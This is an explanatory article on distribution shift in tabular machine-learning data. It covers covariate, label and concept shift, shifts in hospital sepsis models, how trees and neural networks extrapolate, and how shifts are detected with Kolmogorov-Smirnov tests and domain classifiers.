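# Distribution shift in tabular data: why models fail on test data and how reweighting, decorrelation and normalisation try to prevent it

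## Kinds of distribution shift in tabular data

Tabular data have one row for each patient, loan or household and one column for each fact about it. A tabular model learns to predict one column, such as whether a patient develops sepsis, from the others. Distribution shift (also called dataset shift) is a difference between the population from which the training rows were drawn and the population on which the model is later used. It can lower the model's accuracy even when the code is correct.

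US hospitals saw a large shift in the spring of 2020. Many of them used the Epic Sepsis Model, commercial software that scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis (organ damage from an uncontrolled response to infection) and alerts staff when the score passes a set threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after its nurses reported getting too many.

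Some of the extra alerts were presumably correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective operations and the remaining patients were sicker, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares the results of another sepsis model, trained on intensive-care stays from 2008–2010, in that period and in 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more septic patient and raised seven more false alarms in the later period.

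### How a tabular model learns

The columns that a model reads are its features, X, and the column that it predicts is the outcome, Y. A loss function L(y, f(x)) measures how far the prediction f(x) lies from the true outcome y, for instance as the squared difference. Ordinary training searches a family of functions for the f with the smallest average loss over the n training rows:

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

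Empirical risk minimisation fits a model by minimising its average loss on the training rows, but the modeller wants a low loss on future rows. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that this approach assumes future rows come from the same population as the training rows. If they do not, collecting more rows from the old source will not help.

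Three families of model are common in work on tabular data. Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, are small decision trees fitted one after another, each correcting the errors left by those before it. Neural networks turn a row, or each value in it, into an embedding (a learned vector of numbers) and compute the prediction from that. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are neural networks pretrained on many tables. They read the training rows of a new table as context and predict without further fitting. Trees can still be more accurate than these newer models. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 on nine numerical datasets with real shifts.

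Modellers usually check a model on a random part of the table that they kept out of training. This measures in-distribution accuracy, because a random split contains no shift. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on the test distribution, meaning the distribution of the rows that arrive after deployment. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, define the shift gap as out-of-distribution accuracy minus in-distribution accuracy. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that internal checks almost always overstate a model's performance, and that the Epic model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis when outsiders tested it at a large academic centre.

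### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write P for the training distribution and Q for the test distribution. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution of features and outcome:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each combination of features occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for a row with those features. P(Y) is the share of rows with each outcome, and P(X|Y) is how often each combination of features occurs among rows with a given outcome. The kinds of shift are named according to which of these distributions changes.

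Under covariate shift, P(X) changes to Q(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, so the test distribution is Q(X) P(Y|X). The cancelled operations of 2020 would be an example if they left the wards with patients who had worse readings, and if patients with the same readings had the same risk of sepsis as before.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes to Q(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same, so the joint distribution becomes Q(Y) P(X|Y). For example, sepsis may become more common while septic patients present the same way as before. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends this assumption where the outcome causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. P(Y|X) also changes under label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model whose only feature is a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal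 times but much stronger evidence in an epidemic. The new prevalence accounts for the whole change in P(Y|X), so Bayes' rule can correct the old predictions by multiplying each predicted probability by Q(y)/P(y) and rescaling them to sum to one.

Concept shift is any change in P(Y|X), whatever its cause. If a new virus caused fever in many patients without sepsis, fever would be a weaker sign of sepsis than it was in the training data.

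A model with a single feature, fever, shows how differently these cases can turn out. Suppose that in the training data 2% of patients have sepsis, and that fever occurs in 80% of septic patients and 10% of the others. About 11% of all patients then have a fever. After deployment the figure rises to 17%. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any numbers of this kind:

| What happened | Patients with fever | Risk of sepsis given fever | Patients with sepsis |
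|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 11.4% | 14% | 2% |
| Covariate shift: more feverish patients, same risk for each | 17% | 14% | 2.8% |
| Label shift: more sepsis, same symptoms | 17% | 47% | 10% |
| Concept shift: a virus causes fever in 16% of patients without sepsis | 17% | 9% | 2% |

A modeller who sees only the temperatures cannot tell the last three rows apart, even though the right prediction for a feverish patient differs fivefold between them. Similarly, the jump in Epic alerts from 9% to 21% is not enough to tell which of the three rows applies.

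Concept shift can also leave the features unchanged. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested this on ten datasets by permuting the class labels of the test rows and leaving the features alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten datasets, the shift detector's AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift baseline, and no other detector that works without labels could have done better. Permuting the labels this way is an extreme case. The virus in the table above does change the features, but the change looks like something else.

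All these definitions also need some overlap between the two populations. If a hospital that has treated only adults begins to admit children, P(Y|X) is undefined for a four-year-old under the training distribution, so there is no earlier relation to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined here and cannot be estimated from any amount of data.

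### Why real shifts mix the three

Gardner and colleagues describe nearly all real shifts as an unknown mixture of the three kinds. The usual cause is a relevant variable that nobody recorded. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) call this variable U and study what happens when its distribution changes between two places or periods. If U affects only the outcome Y, and Y shapes the features X, the result is pure label shift. If U affects only X, and X determines Y, the result is pure covariate shift. But U commonly affects both. For example, an unrecorded viral infection affects both a patient's temperature and the risk of sepsis. P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can then all change at once. In all these cases the joint distribution of X and Y for a given value of U stays fixed, but this is of little help when U is not in the table.

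Whether a shift is benign can therefore depend on a column that the modeller never had. Dockès and colleagues simulate a study that predicts tumour volume from a scan reading, which is the sum of the volume, the dose of contrast agent and noise. Two kinds of selection would produce training tables with the same columns but different shifts. If the study excludes scans because of how they look, selection depends on X alone and causes only covariate shift. If patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the study, the doses in the training data are higher than usual. A given reading then corresponds to a smaller tumour in the training data than in the clinic, so the model underestimates tumour volume there.

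Such unrecorded variables are common in tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts tables with photographs, which people label consistently wherever the picture comes from. In Reddy and colleagues' example, a model uses household attributes to predict who receives food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so identical households in different states can have different outcomes. The mix of households also differs between states.

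Many features can shift at once in hospital data. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) compared three intensive-care cohorts, one Swiss and two American, with 216,536 stays in total. Of 48 measurements taken over time, between 18 and 29 differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum, depending on the pair of cohorts. In samples this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant. The two American cohorts had the highest number of significant differences (29), but only seven were of medium or large size, compared with 16 and 18 for the two pairs that included the Swiss cohort. These are all differences in P(X). Tranchellini and colleagues also list labelling practices and clinical protocols among the things that vary between sites, and those can change P(Y|X).

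### Columns that go missing

The test data may also lack a column that the training data had, because a laboratory has dropped a blood test or another hospital never ordered it. Unlike a change in the column's distribution, which still leaves a true value for every patient, a missing column leaves no value at all, and a conventional model can't run until one is filled in.

*TabFSBench* (2025) is a benchmark for this problem, which it calls feature shift. It tests 24 models on 12 datasets, removing a growing share of the columns from the test rows and filling each gap with the column's training mean, or its most frequent value if the column is categorical. Models generally lost more performance when the removed columns were more strongly correlated with the outcome. The sum of those correlations had a correlation of 0.74 with the loss of performance.

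Removing columns also changed how the models ranked. On two-class tasks, XGBoost ranked third of 24 with every column present, but lost about a fifth of its accuracy and fell to 23rd when 40% of the columns were removed. CatBoost fell only from second to fourth. NODE, a neural network built from soft decision trees, lost just 3% of its accuracy but moved only from 22nd to 20th, so a small relative loss doesn't by itself make a model a good choice.

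Filling a missing column with its mean creates both a covariate shift and a concept shift. Every test patient gets the same average blood result, including those whose true result was alarming, so an average result no longer indicates the level of risk that the model learned to associate with it. *TabFSBench* omits the reverse case, in which new columns appear after training, because conventional models ignore them.

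### What the modeller may know about the test data

The choice of defence depends on the kind of shift and on what the modeller can see before deploying the model. In the table below, a domain is a group of rows with a common origin, such as one hospital, state or year.

| Available information | Defences it permits | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the test data | Ordinary training on varied data; distributionally robust optimisation; decorrelation within the training rows | Aiming at one particular test distribution |
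| Training rows from several domains | The above, plus penalties on unequal loss across domains, alignment of embeddings between domains, and validation on whole domains kept out of training | Changes unlike any difference between the training domains |
| Unlabelled test rows | The defences in the first row, plus importance weighting, alignment of features with the test rows, and estimation of the new outcome shares | Detecting concept shift that leaves the features alone |
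| A few labelled test rows | All defences for unlabelled rows, plus a direct measure of the lost accuracy, fine-tuning or retraining, and training on old and new rows together | Precise estimates for rare outcomes and small groups |

With no information about the test data, the modeller has to guess what might change. Distributionally robust optimisation makes the guess explicit by minimising the worst loss over a set of distributions near the training distribution. Decorrelation weakens the dependence between features, or between the dimensions of an embedding, in case that dependence does not hold in the test data. Data from several training domains provide some evidence about what will stay the same, since a relation that holds in nine hospitals is more likely to hold in a tenth. Methods that use this evidence are called domain generalisation methods. They cannot always be used, because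 only ten of the 15 prediction tasks in Gardner and colleagues' benchmark have more than one training domain.

Methods that use unlabelled test rows belong to domain adaptation. Importance weighting multiplies each training row's loss by the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which is how much more common such a row is in the test distribution than in the training distribution. The modeller can estimate this ratio from features alone. But weighting requires the two distributions to overlap, and Dockès and colleagues point out that no set of weights will make a dataset of men resemble the general population.

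If the shift is label shift, the new prevalence can be estimated from unlabelled rows. Lipton and colleagues' method uses the predictions of any classifier whose error rates on the training distribution are known. In the invented example, fever can serve as the classifier, since it flags 80% of septic patients and 10% of the rest. If it flags 17% of the test patients, the new prevalence q must satisfy 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.17, so q is 10%. This is correct for the label-shift row of the fever table. For the concept-shift row, the same calculation also gives 10%, which is five times the true figure, and the error can't be detected from the unlabelled data. Checking which kind of shift has occurred requires labels, though *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that a test for changed outcome shares needs fewer of them than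 a test for concept shift.

Labelled test rows also help the modeller decide which remedy to pay for. Using the example of predicting employment from census data, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) matches the remedy to the cause: reweighting the existing rows, finding and recording a missing variable, or collecting new rows from the target population. A few labels are less useful when the outcome is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, 200 labelled patients include about four with sepsis. In Tranchellini and colleagues' comparison of retraining strategies, the smallest category of target data includes up to 8,000 intensive-care stays.

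## How a shift in the features makes a model fail

Covariate shift harms a model's accuracy when the model is wrong for some kinds of row and those kinds are more common in the test data than in the training data. If P(Y|X) stays the same and the model has learned it correctly, its predictions remain right for any mixture of rows.

### When covariate shift does little harm

A family of models is correctly specified (or well specified) if one of its members equals the true relation between features and outcome. Suppose that the outcome is f\*(x) plus noise with mean zero and variance σ²(x). For rows with features x, a model f then has an expected squared error of

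σ²(x) + (f\*(x) − f(x))²

No model can remove the noise, and the squared gap is smallest when f(x) equals f\*(x), so f\* gives the best prediction at every x. A shift from P(X) to Q(X) changes how much each x counts in the average error, but f\* has the lowest average error under both. In the slides for *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) gives the same argument for models that predict a whole probability distribution.

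Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make the training outcomes most probable, which is empirical risk minimisation with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that if the model is correctly specified and the sample is large enough, equal weights on the training rows are the best choice of weights, even under covariate shift. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to finite samples and to algorithms other than weighted maximum likelihood. It showed that no algorithm can lower the worst-case error below that of maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor.

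How often real models meet this condition is debatable. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they can represent almost any relation, which makes them approximately well specified. But a flexible model learns the relation only where it has training rows. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge a proof that ordinary training is suboptimal under covariate shift for kernel methods, a flexible family without a fixed set of parameters.

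### A line fitted to a parabola

A misspecified model can't fit the outcome well everywhere, so training favours a good fit in the regions where most training rows lie. A simple example has one feature x, an outcome y = x² with no noise, and a model that can only fit straight lines.

Let x be uniform on [0,1] in training. The best slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the two means, 1/2 and 1/3, which gives

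f(x) = x − 1/6

The line's mean squared error on the training data is 1/180, or about 0.0056. If x is uniform on [1,2] in the test data and the outcome is still x², the change is pure covariate shift. The same line's error then rises to 241/180, or about 1.34, which is 241 times the training error.

A straight line could have done much better on [1,2]. The best line there is 3x − 13/6, and its error is again 1/180.

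| x | True value x² | Best line on [0,1] | Best line on [1,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | −2.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.83 | 3.83 |

The two ranges meet only at x = 1, so the example combines misspecification with a lack of overlap. To see misspecification alone, let 10% of the training rows come from [1,2] and 90% from [0,1]. The best line for this mixture has a slope of about 1.62, and its error on [1,2] is about 0.29, down from 1.34 but still 51 times the lowest error a line can achieve there. Collecting more rows in the same proportions does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same line. Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified cases like this, ordinary maximum likelihood never reaches the best model for the test distribution, however large the sample, while a weighted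 version does.

### Bad fit or harder cases

A higher loss on the test data does not by itself mean that the model fits them badly. The test rows may simply be harder to predict. Relative regret separates these explanations by comparing the model's test loss with the best achievable test loss:

relative regret = (L_Q(f) − L_Q\*) / L_Q\*

L_Q(f) is the average loss of the model f on the test distribution, and L_Q\* is the lowest average loss that any model of the same family could reach there. For the line and the parabola, L_Q(f) is 241/180 and L_Q\* is 1/180, so the relative regret is 240. A line can fit the parabola at least as well on the test range as on the training range, so the whole loss of accuracy comes from using the line fitted to the training range.

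The invented fever model from the previous section shows the opposite case. In training, 11.4% of patients have a fever, and the risk of sepsis is 14% with a fever and about 0.5% without. Suppose the model has learned both risks exactly, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for none). Feverish patients then have an average loss of 0.121 and the others 0.004, because an outcome with a 14% chance is harder to predict than one with a 0.5% chance. If covariate shift raises the share of feverish patients to 17%, the overall loss rises by 37%, from 0.018 to 0.024. The relative regret is still zero, so neither retraining nor reweighting could improve the model, but adding a column that distinguishes septic fevers from harmless ones could.

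Most real drops contain some of each. The rise in loss from training to test splits into two parts:

L_Q(f) − L_P(f) = [L_Q(f) − L_Q\*] + [L_Q\* − L_P(f)]

The bracket with L_Q(f) measures the loss due to the bad fit, and the bracket with L_P(f) measures the change in difficulty. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* gives an example of changed difficulty in employment data, where the new state may have more people from demographic groups that were already hard for the model to predict.

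To estimate L_Q\*, a modeller needs enough labelled test rows to train a second model of the same family on some and test it on the rest. With too few rows, the second model will be poor, so the estimate of L_Q\* will be too high and the relative regret too low. The relative regret also depends on the model family. A quadratic model could predict the parabola perfectly, so L_Q\* is zero for quadratics and the ratio is infinite. In that case the difference L_Q(f) − L_Q\* is more useful.

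### Too few training rows where the test rows fall

Even a correctly specified model has to estimate its parameters from a finite sample, and covariate shift can magnify the errors in those estimates. Ge and colleagues show that the excess test loss (the loss above that of the true parameters) is roughly proportional to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training rows and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test distributions. The inverse of I_S describes how uncertain the parameter estimates are, and I_T describes how much an error in each parameter costs on the test data. A shift is expensive when the test loss depends heavily on parameters that the training rows barely pin down.

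Suppose a linear regression has d independent features, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data, and with a vector of means α and variance s² in the test data. The trace is then ‖α‖² + s²d. With ten features and unchanged variances, it is 10 without a shift, 20 if every mean moves by one standard deviation, and 100 if every mean moves by three. In the last case, it would take about ten times as many training rows to reach the excess loss the model would have had without a shift.

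Features that have no effect on the outcome can also increase the loss when they shift. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, the features move a distance r in a direction that is irrelevant to the outcome, and the bound on the excess loss grows in proportion to d + r². The true coefficient in that direction is zero, but the model estimates it with a small error, which a large shift multiplies.

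In the parabola example, misspecification can cause much more error than scarce data. Suppose y is x² plus noise with variance σ², and the model is now a quadratic, which is correctly specified. With n training rows from [0,1], its average excess squared error is about 3σ²/n on [0,1] and 255σ²/n on [1,2], so the shift makes the estimation error 85 times larger. With 1,000 rows and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the excess error on [1,2] is only 0.0026, compared with 1.34 for the straight line. More rows would reduce the quadratic's error further.

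In a decision tree, each leaf predicts the average outcome of the training rows in it. With four rows, the standard error of that average is half the standard deviation of the outcomes. If 1% of the training rows but 40% of the test rows fall into such small leaves, the errors in these leaves have almost no effect on in-distribution accuracy but count 40 times as much after the shift. A minimum leaf size does not necessarily solve the problem, because it merges the scarce rows with more common neighbours that may have different outcomes.

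When a table grows over time, the training data often has few rows that resemble future ones. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, studied this on TabReD, a benchmark of tables with time stamps. Its standard procedure reserves the latest rows before the test period for validation, so models don't train on them. When Cai and Ye used training rows closer to the test period, with the same validation and test sets, the models did better around that period. Splitting the rows at random, which also puts recent rows into the training set, helped most for retrieval-based models, which predict from the nearest training rows. These results are consistent with a shortage of similar training rows, but recent rows may also reflect a more recent P(Y|X), and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

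### Outside the range of the training data

When test rows fall where there are no training rows, the prediction depends on how the model extrapolates. A decision tree splits only between feature values seen in training, so its outermost leaves extend indefinitely. Wang, He and Hahn (2022) point out in *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* that a standard tree therefore predicts the same constant throughout such a leaf, however far the new row is from the training data. The same is true of random forests, XGBoost and BART (a Bayesian sum of trees).

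A neural network with ReLU units extrapolates in a straight line instead. A ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network consists of linear pieces joined together, and the outermost pieces extend indefinitely. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on various nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range, along directions from the origin. The lines explained more than 99% of the variance in each direction, and the predictions often became linear close to the training data.

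Applied to the parabola, idealised versions of these models give very different errors:

| Model fitted on [0,1] | Squared error on [0,1] | Prediction beyond x = 1 | Squared error on [1,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0056 | x − 1/6 | 1.34 |
| Tree with very small leaves | almost 0 | 1 | 2.53 |
| ReLU network that follows the curve to the edge | almost 0 | 2x − 1 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic | 0 | x² | 0 |

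The tree is much more accurate than the straight line on the training data but much less accurate on the test data. Real shifts rarely move every row out of range, and such reversals are not typical. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that the known relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in classical tabular models also holds for nine tabular foundation models.

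The ReLU network does well in the table because the test range is close to the training range, but its error grows without limit further out. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted small networks to x² on [−3,3] and tested them on [−6,6]. The ReLU network continued roughly as 6x − 9 to the right. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the true value at both ends is 36. A network of GELU units, a smoothed form of ReLU common in transformers, followed the parabola most closely within this range. At x = 200, however, a GELU network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

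Networks with normalisation layers or bounded outputs behave differently. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the predictions of networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant, close to the best prediction that ignores the features. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

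Neither a tree's constant nor a network's straight line is the right extrapolation in general. If the effect of a drug levels off at high doses, the constant will be a better guess than a rising line. A network extrapolates well if the true relation is also linear beyond the data, but Xu and colleagues' proof of this also requires training rows in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, networks that had learned a linear function made large errors when one feature had been constant in training, or when some features had taken only positive or only negative values. Correlated features are risky partly because they can leave some combinations of values out of the training data, which can cause the same failure.

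Tree models also tend not to show when a prediction is unreliable. BART reports an interval with each prediction, but Wang, He and Hahn found its intervals much too narrow outside the training range, because none of its trees has a split there. They fitted a Gaussian process inside each leaf, which makes the uncertainty grow with distance from the data. In simulations, the new intervals covered the true values nearly as often as intended. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) uses a similar construction and warns that ordinary linear models in the leaves avoid flat predictions but are overconfident. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) instead uses trees to predict the parameters of a forecasting model, which can then produce values beyond the training range even if the parameters are constant in each leaf.

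### Proxies that stop tracking the cause

Many columns predict the outcome only because they reflect something the table does not record. The number of blood tests doctors order, for example, has little effect on how long a patient stays in hospital. It predicts the length of stay because doctors order more tests for sicker patients. If the hospital then introduces a routine panel for some departments, the number of tests becomes a weaker sign of how sick a patient is.

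Suppose severity C has mean 0 and variance 1, and length of stay, on the same scale, equals C. The recorded feature is X = C + e, where e is noise with variance 0.25 in training. The best linear prediction is 0.8X, with a mean squared error of 0.2. After the change in testing practice, the variance of e is 4. The old model's error rises to 2.6, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting the average stay for everyone.

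The best linear prediction is now 0.2X, with an error of 0.8. Bad fit therefore accounts for 1.8 of the total increase of 2.4, because the old slope is too steep. Retraining on new rows would remove this part. The other 0.6 would remain because the feature carries less information than before, and only a better measure of severity could remove it.

This is a concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), even though severity affects length of stay exactly as before. Reweighting the training rows, as if for covariate shift, would leave the slope almost unchanged. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift across 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets. A failed proxy is only one possible cause of such changes.

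### Engineered features that magnify a shift

Modellers often add columns computed from other columns, and these can shift more than their inputs do. If incomes fall by 30% and debts stay the same, the ratio of debt to income rises by 43%. If two features each rise by 30%, their product rises by 69%. Ratios are most fragile when the denominator can come close to zero, because a small absolute change in the denominator can then move the ratio far outside its training range.

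Summing can also magnify a shift. Suppose a feature is the sum of 24 hourly readings that vary independently, and the mean of each reading rises by half a standard deviation. The mean of the sum then rises by 2.4 of its own standard deviations, because the shifts add up while much of the random variation cancels out. If the readings move together, the variation does not cancel, and the mean of the sum rises by only half a standard deviation.

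*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports a failure involving such a feature. An XGBoost model predicted thresholds for network alarms, and one of its inputs was a windowed sum that never exceeded 7.5 in training but reached 15.3 on the most stressful day in the test data. The model's R² was −12.46 for one threshold and −113.44 for another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the test average. The paper attributes the failure to the trees' inability to extrapolate and recommends neural networks for extreme events. That explanation is plausible, but R² divides the error by the variation in the test outcomes, so a threshold that hardly varied would also produce a very negative score. A neural network would be safer only if it extrapolated these thresholds better than the trees did.

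Target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of its training rows, can also go out of date. Suppose 5% of borrowers in one postcode defaulted in the training data. If a large employer closes and the rate rises to 15%, the encoded value no longer matches the default rate, but it stays at 0.05 until someone recomputes it from new outcomes. Encoded values are also unreliable for postcodes with only a few training rows, and they affect more predictions if those postcodes become more common.

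But feature engineering can also make a model more robust. The ratio of debt to income stays the same if inflation raises both by 10%. Xu and colleagues argue that networks extrapolate nonlinear relations well when the modeller builds the right nonlinearity into the features or the architecture. In the parabola example, this means adding a column for x². From the training range [0,1] to the test range [1,2], the mean of x moves by 3.5 training standard deviations and the mean of x² by 6.7, yet a linear model that includes x² predicts the test data perfectly. The size of a feature shift is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy the model will lose.

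## Finding out what has shifted and what it costs

A modeller who suspects a shift can test each column on its own, train a classifier to tell training rows from test rows, and then calculate how much of the lost accuracy comes from each kind of shift. The first two steps need only the features of the test rows, but the third also needs outcomes for at least some of those rows.

### Testing one column at a time

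The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of one numerical column in two samples. For any value z, let F_P(z) be the share of training rows with a value of at most z, and F_Q(z) the same share among the test rows. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

If 40% of the training patients but only 25% of the test patients are 50 or younger, and the gap is no larger at any other age, D is 0.15. With n training rows and m test rows, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

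1.358 √((n + m) / (nm))

A gap of 0.15 is significant with 500 rows in each sample, where the threshold is 0.086, but not with 100, where the threshold is 0.19. The formula is an approximation that holds when the samples are large and the column has few repeated values. For a categorical column, a chi-squared test compares the counts in each category instead.

Testing many columns makes a false alarm likely. When nothing has shifted, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of one, so with 50 independent columns the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Correlated columns lower this figure, but the expected number of false alarms stays at 2.5. False alarms also build up when monitoring over time, and a weekly test of a single column on fresh data has a 93% chance of at least one in a year.

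The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 columns, a column counts as shifted only if its p-value is below 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the columns are correlated. But the correction also raises the constant in the threshold from 1.358 to 1.949, so a shift has to be about 44% larger to reach significance.

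Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared this procedure with a joint test of all columns on simulated shifts. To their surprise, the separate KS tests did about as well, despite the heavy correction. The tests worked best on the model's predicted probabilities, where they detected 51% of the simulated shifts with 200 test rows, compared with 41% on the raw features. The data were images, in which a single pixel means little, so the advantage of testing predictions may be smaller for tables. Testing the predictions takes little compute in any case, and it does not flag shifts in columns that the model does not use.

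### Significant shifts that cost nothing

Even trivial differences are statistically significant in a large enough dataset, as with the intensive-care cohorts described earlier. The table below gives the smallest significant D for two samples of equal size. The last column converts the corrected threshold into a shift in the mean of a normally distributed variable, in standard deviations.

| Rows in each sample | Threshold for D, one column | Threshold for D, 50 columns with Bonferroni | Equivalent shift in the mean |
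|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.087 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

With 100,000 rows in each sample, a shift of 2% of a standard deviation in a column's mean is statistically significant, but few models would lose noticeable accuracy from it.

Rabanser and colleagues found a shift of this kind in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Researchers usually treat its training and test sets as random samples from one population, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The KS test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but Rabanser and colleagues found no harm when they checked for it.

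Even a large shift in an irrelevant column is harmless. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, simulated data in which two columns shifted and accuracy fell by 5.4%. The KS test flagged both columns, although one had no effect on the outcome and the model did not use it.

The test can also miss shifts that matter. If only 1% of the rows change, D can rise by at most 0.01, which is below the threshold even with 10,000 rows in each sample. The test could therefore miss a small group of patients whose predictions are badly wrong. Column-wise tests also cannot detect a change in how columns relate to each other. Suppose two columns have a correlation of 0.8 in training and −0.8 in the test data, but each column's own distribution stays the same. Every single-column KS test then compares two identical distributions, even though many rows in the test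 data combine values in ways that were rare in training.

### Training a classifier to tell the two samples apart

A domain classifier compares whole rows, so it can find such changes. The modeller pools the training and test rows, removes the outcome column, and labels training rows 0 and test rows 1. Any classifier that returns probabilities can then learn to predict this label from the features.

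The usual summary is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen test row gets a higher score than a randomly chosen training row. It is 0.5 if the classifier finds no difference. The modeller has to calculate it on rows that the classifier did not train on, because a flexible classifier can memorise which dataset each row came from. Cross-fitting makes full use of the data by splitting the pooled rows into several parts and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the others.

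Several small shifts can together produce a high AUC. If ten independent, normally distributed columns each move by half a standard deviation, a classifier can reach an AUC of at most 0.64 using one column, but 0.87 using all ten. In the example with the reversed correlation, decision trees can separate the samples by combining the two columns, but a logistic regression on the raw columns stays at 0.5. A low AUC may therefore mean only that the classifier was too simple to detect the shift. Rabanser and colleagues also found that domain classifiers did badly with 100 or fewer test rows.

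The classifier can reach a high AUC even when the model has lost no accuracy. A time stamp or a patient number that keeps rising will separate old rows from new ones perfectly, so the modeller should leave such columns out. It also helps to check which columns the classifier relies on and to look at the rows it most confidently assigns to the test data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling some of these rows and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful from harmless shifts with few labels. But these rows are the least typical of the training data, so the check can miss a concept shift among rows that resemble it.

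Conversely, a low AUC does not rule out a serious loss. In the invented fever example, the best possible domain classifier has an AUC of only 0.528, whichever of the three kinds of shift has occurred.

### From the classifier to the density ratio

The probabilities of the domain classifier also give an estimate of the density ratio. Let α be the share of test rows in the pooled data. By Bayes' rule, a row with features x comes from the test data with probability

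π(x) = α q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x))

Solving for the ratio gives

q(x)/p(x) = [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] × [(1 − α) / α]

Suppose the pool contains 9,000 training patients and 1,000 test patients, so α is 0.1. Fever affects 1,026 of the training patients and 170 of the test patients. A perfect classifier gives each feverish patient a probability of 170/1,196, or 0.142, of coming from the test data. The odds are 170/1,026, or 0.166. Multiplying by 9, the ratio of training to test patients, gives a density ratio of 1.49, which is 17% divided by 11.4%. Without this factor, the estimate would mainly reflect the sample sizes.

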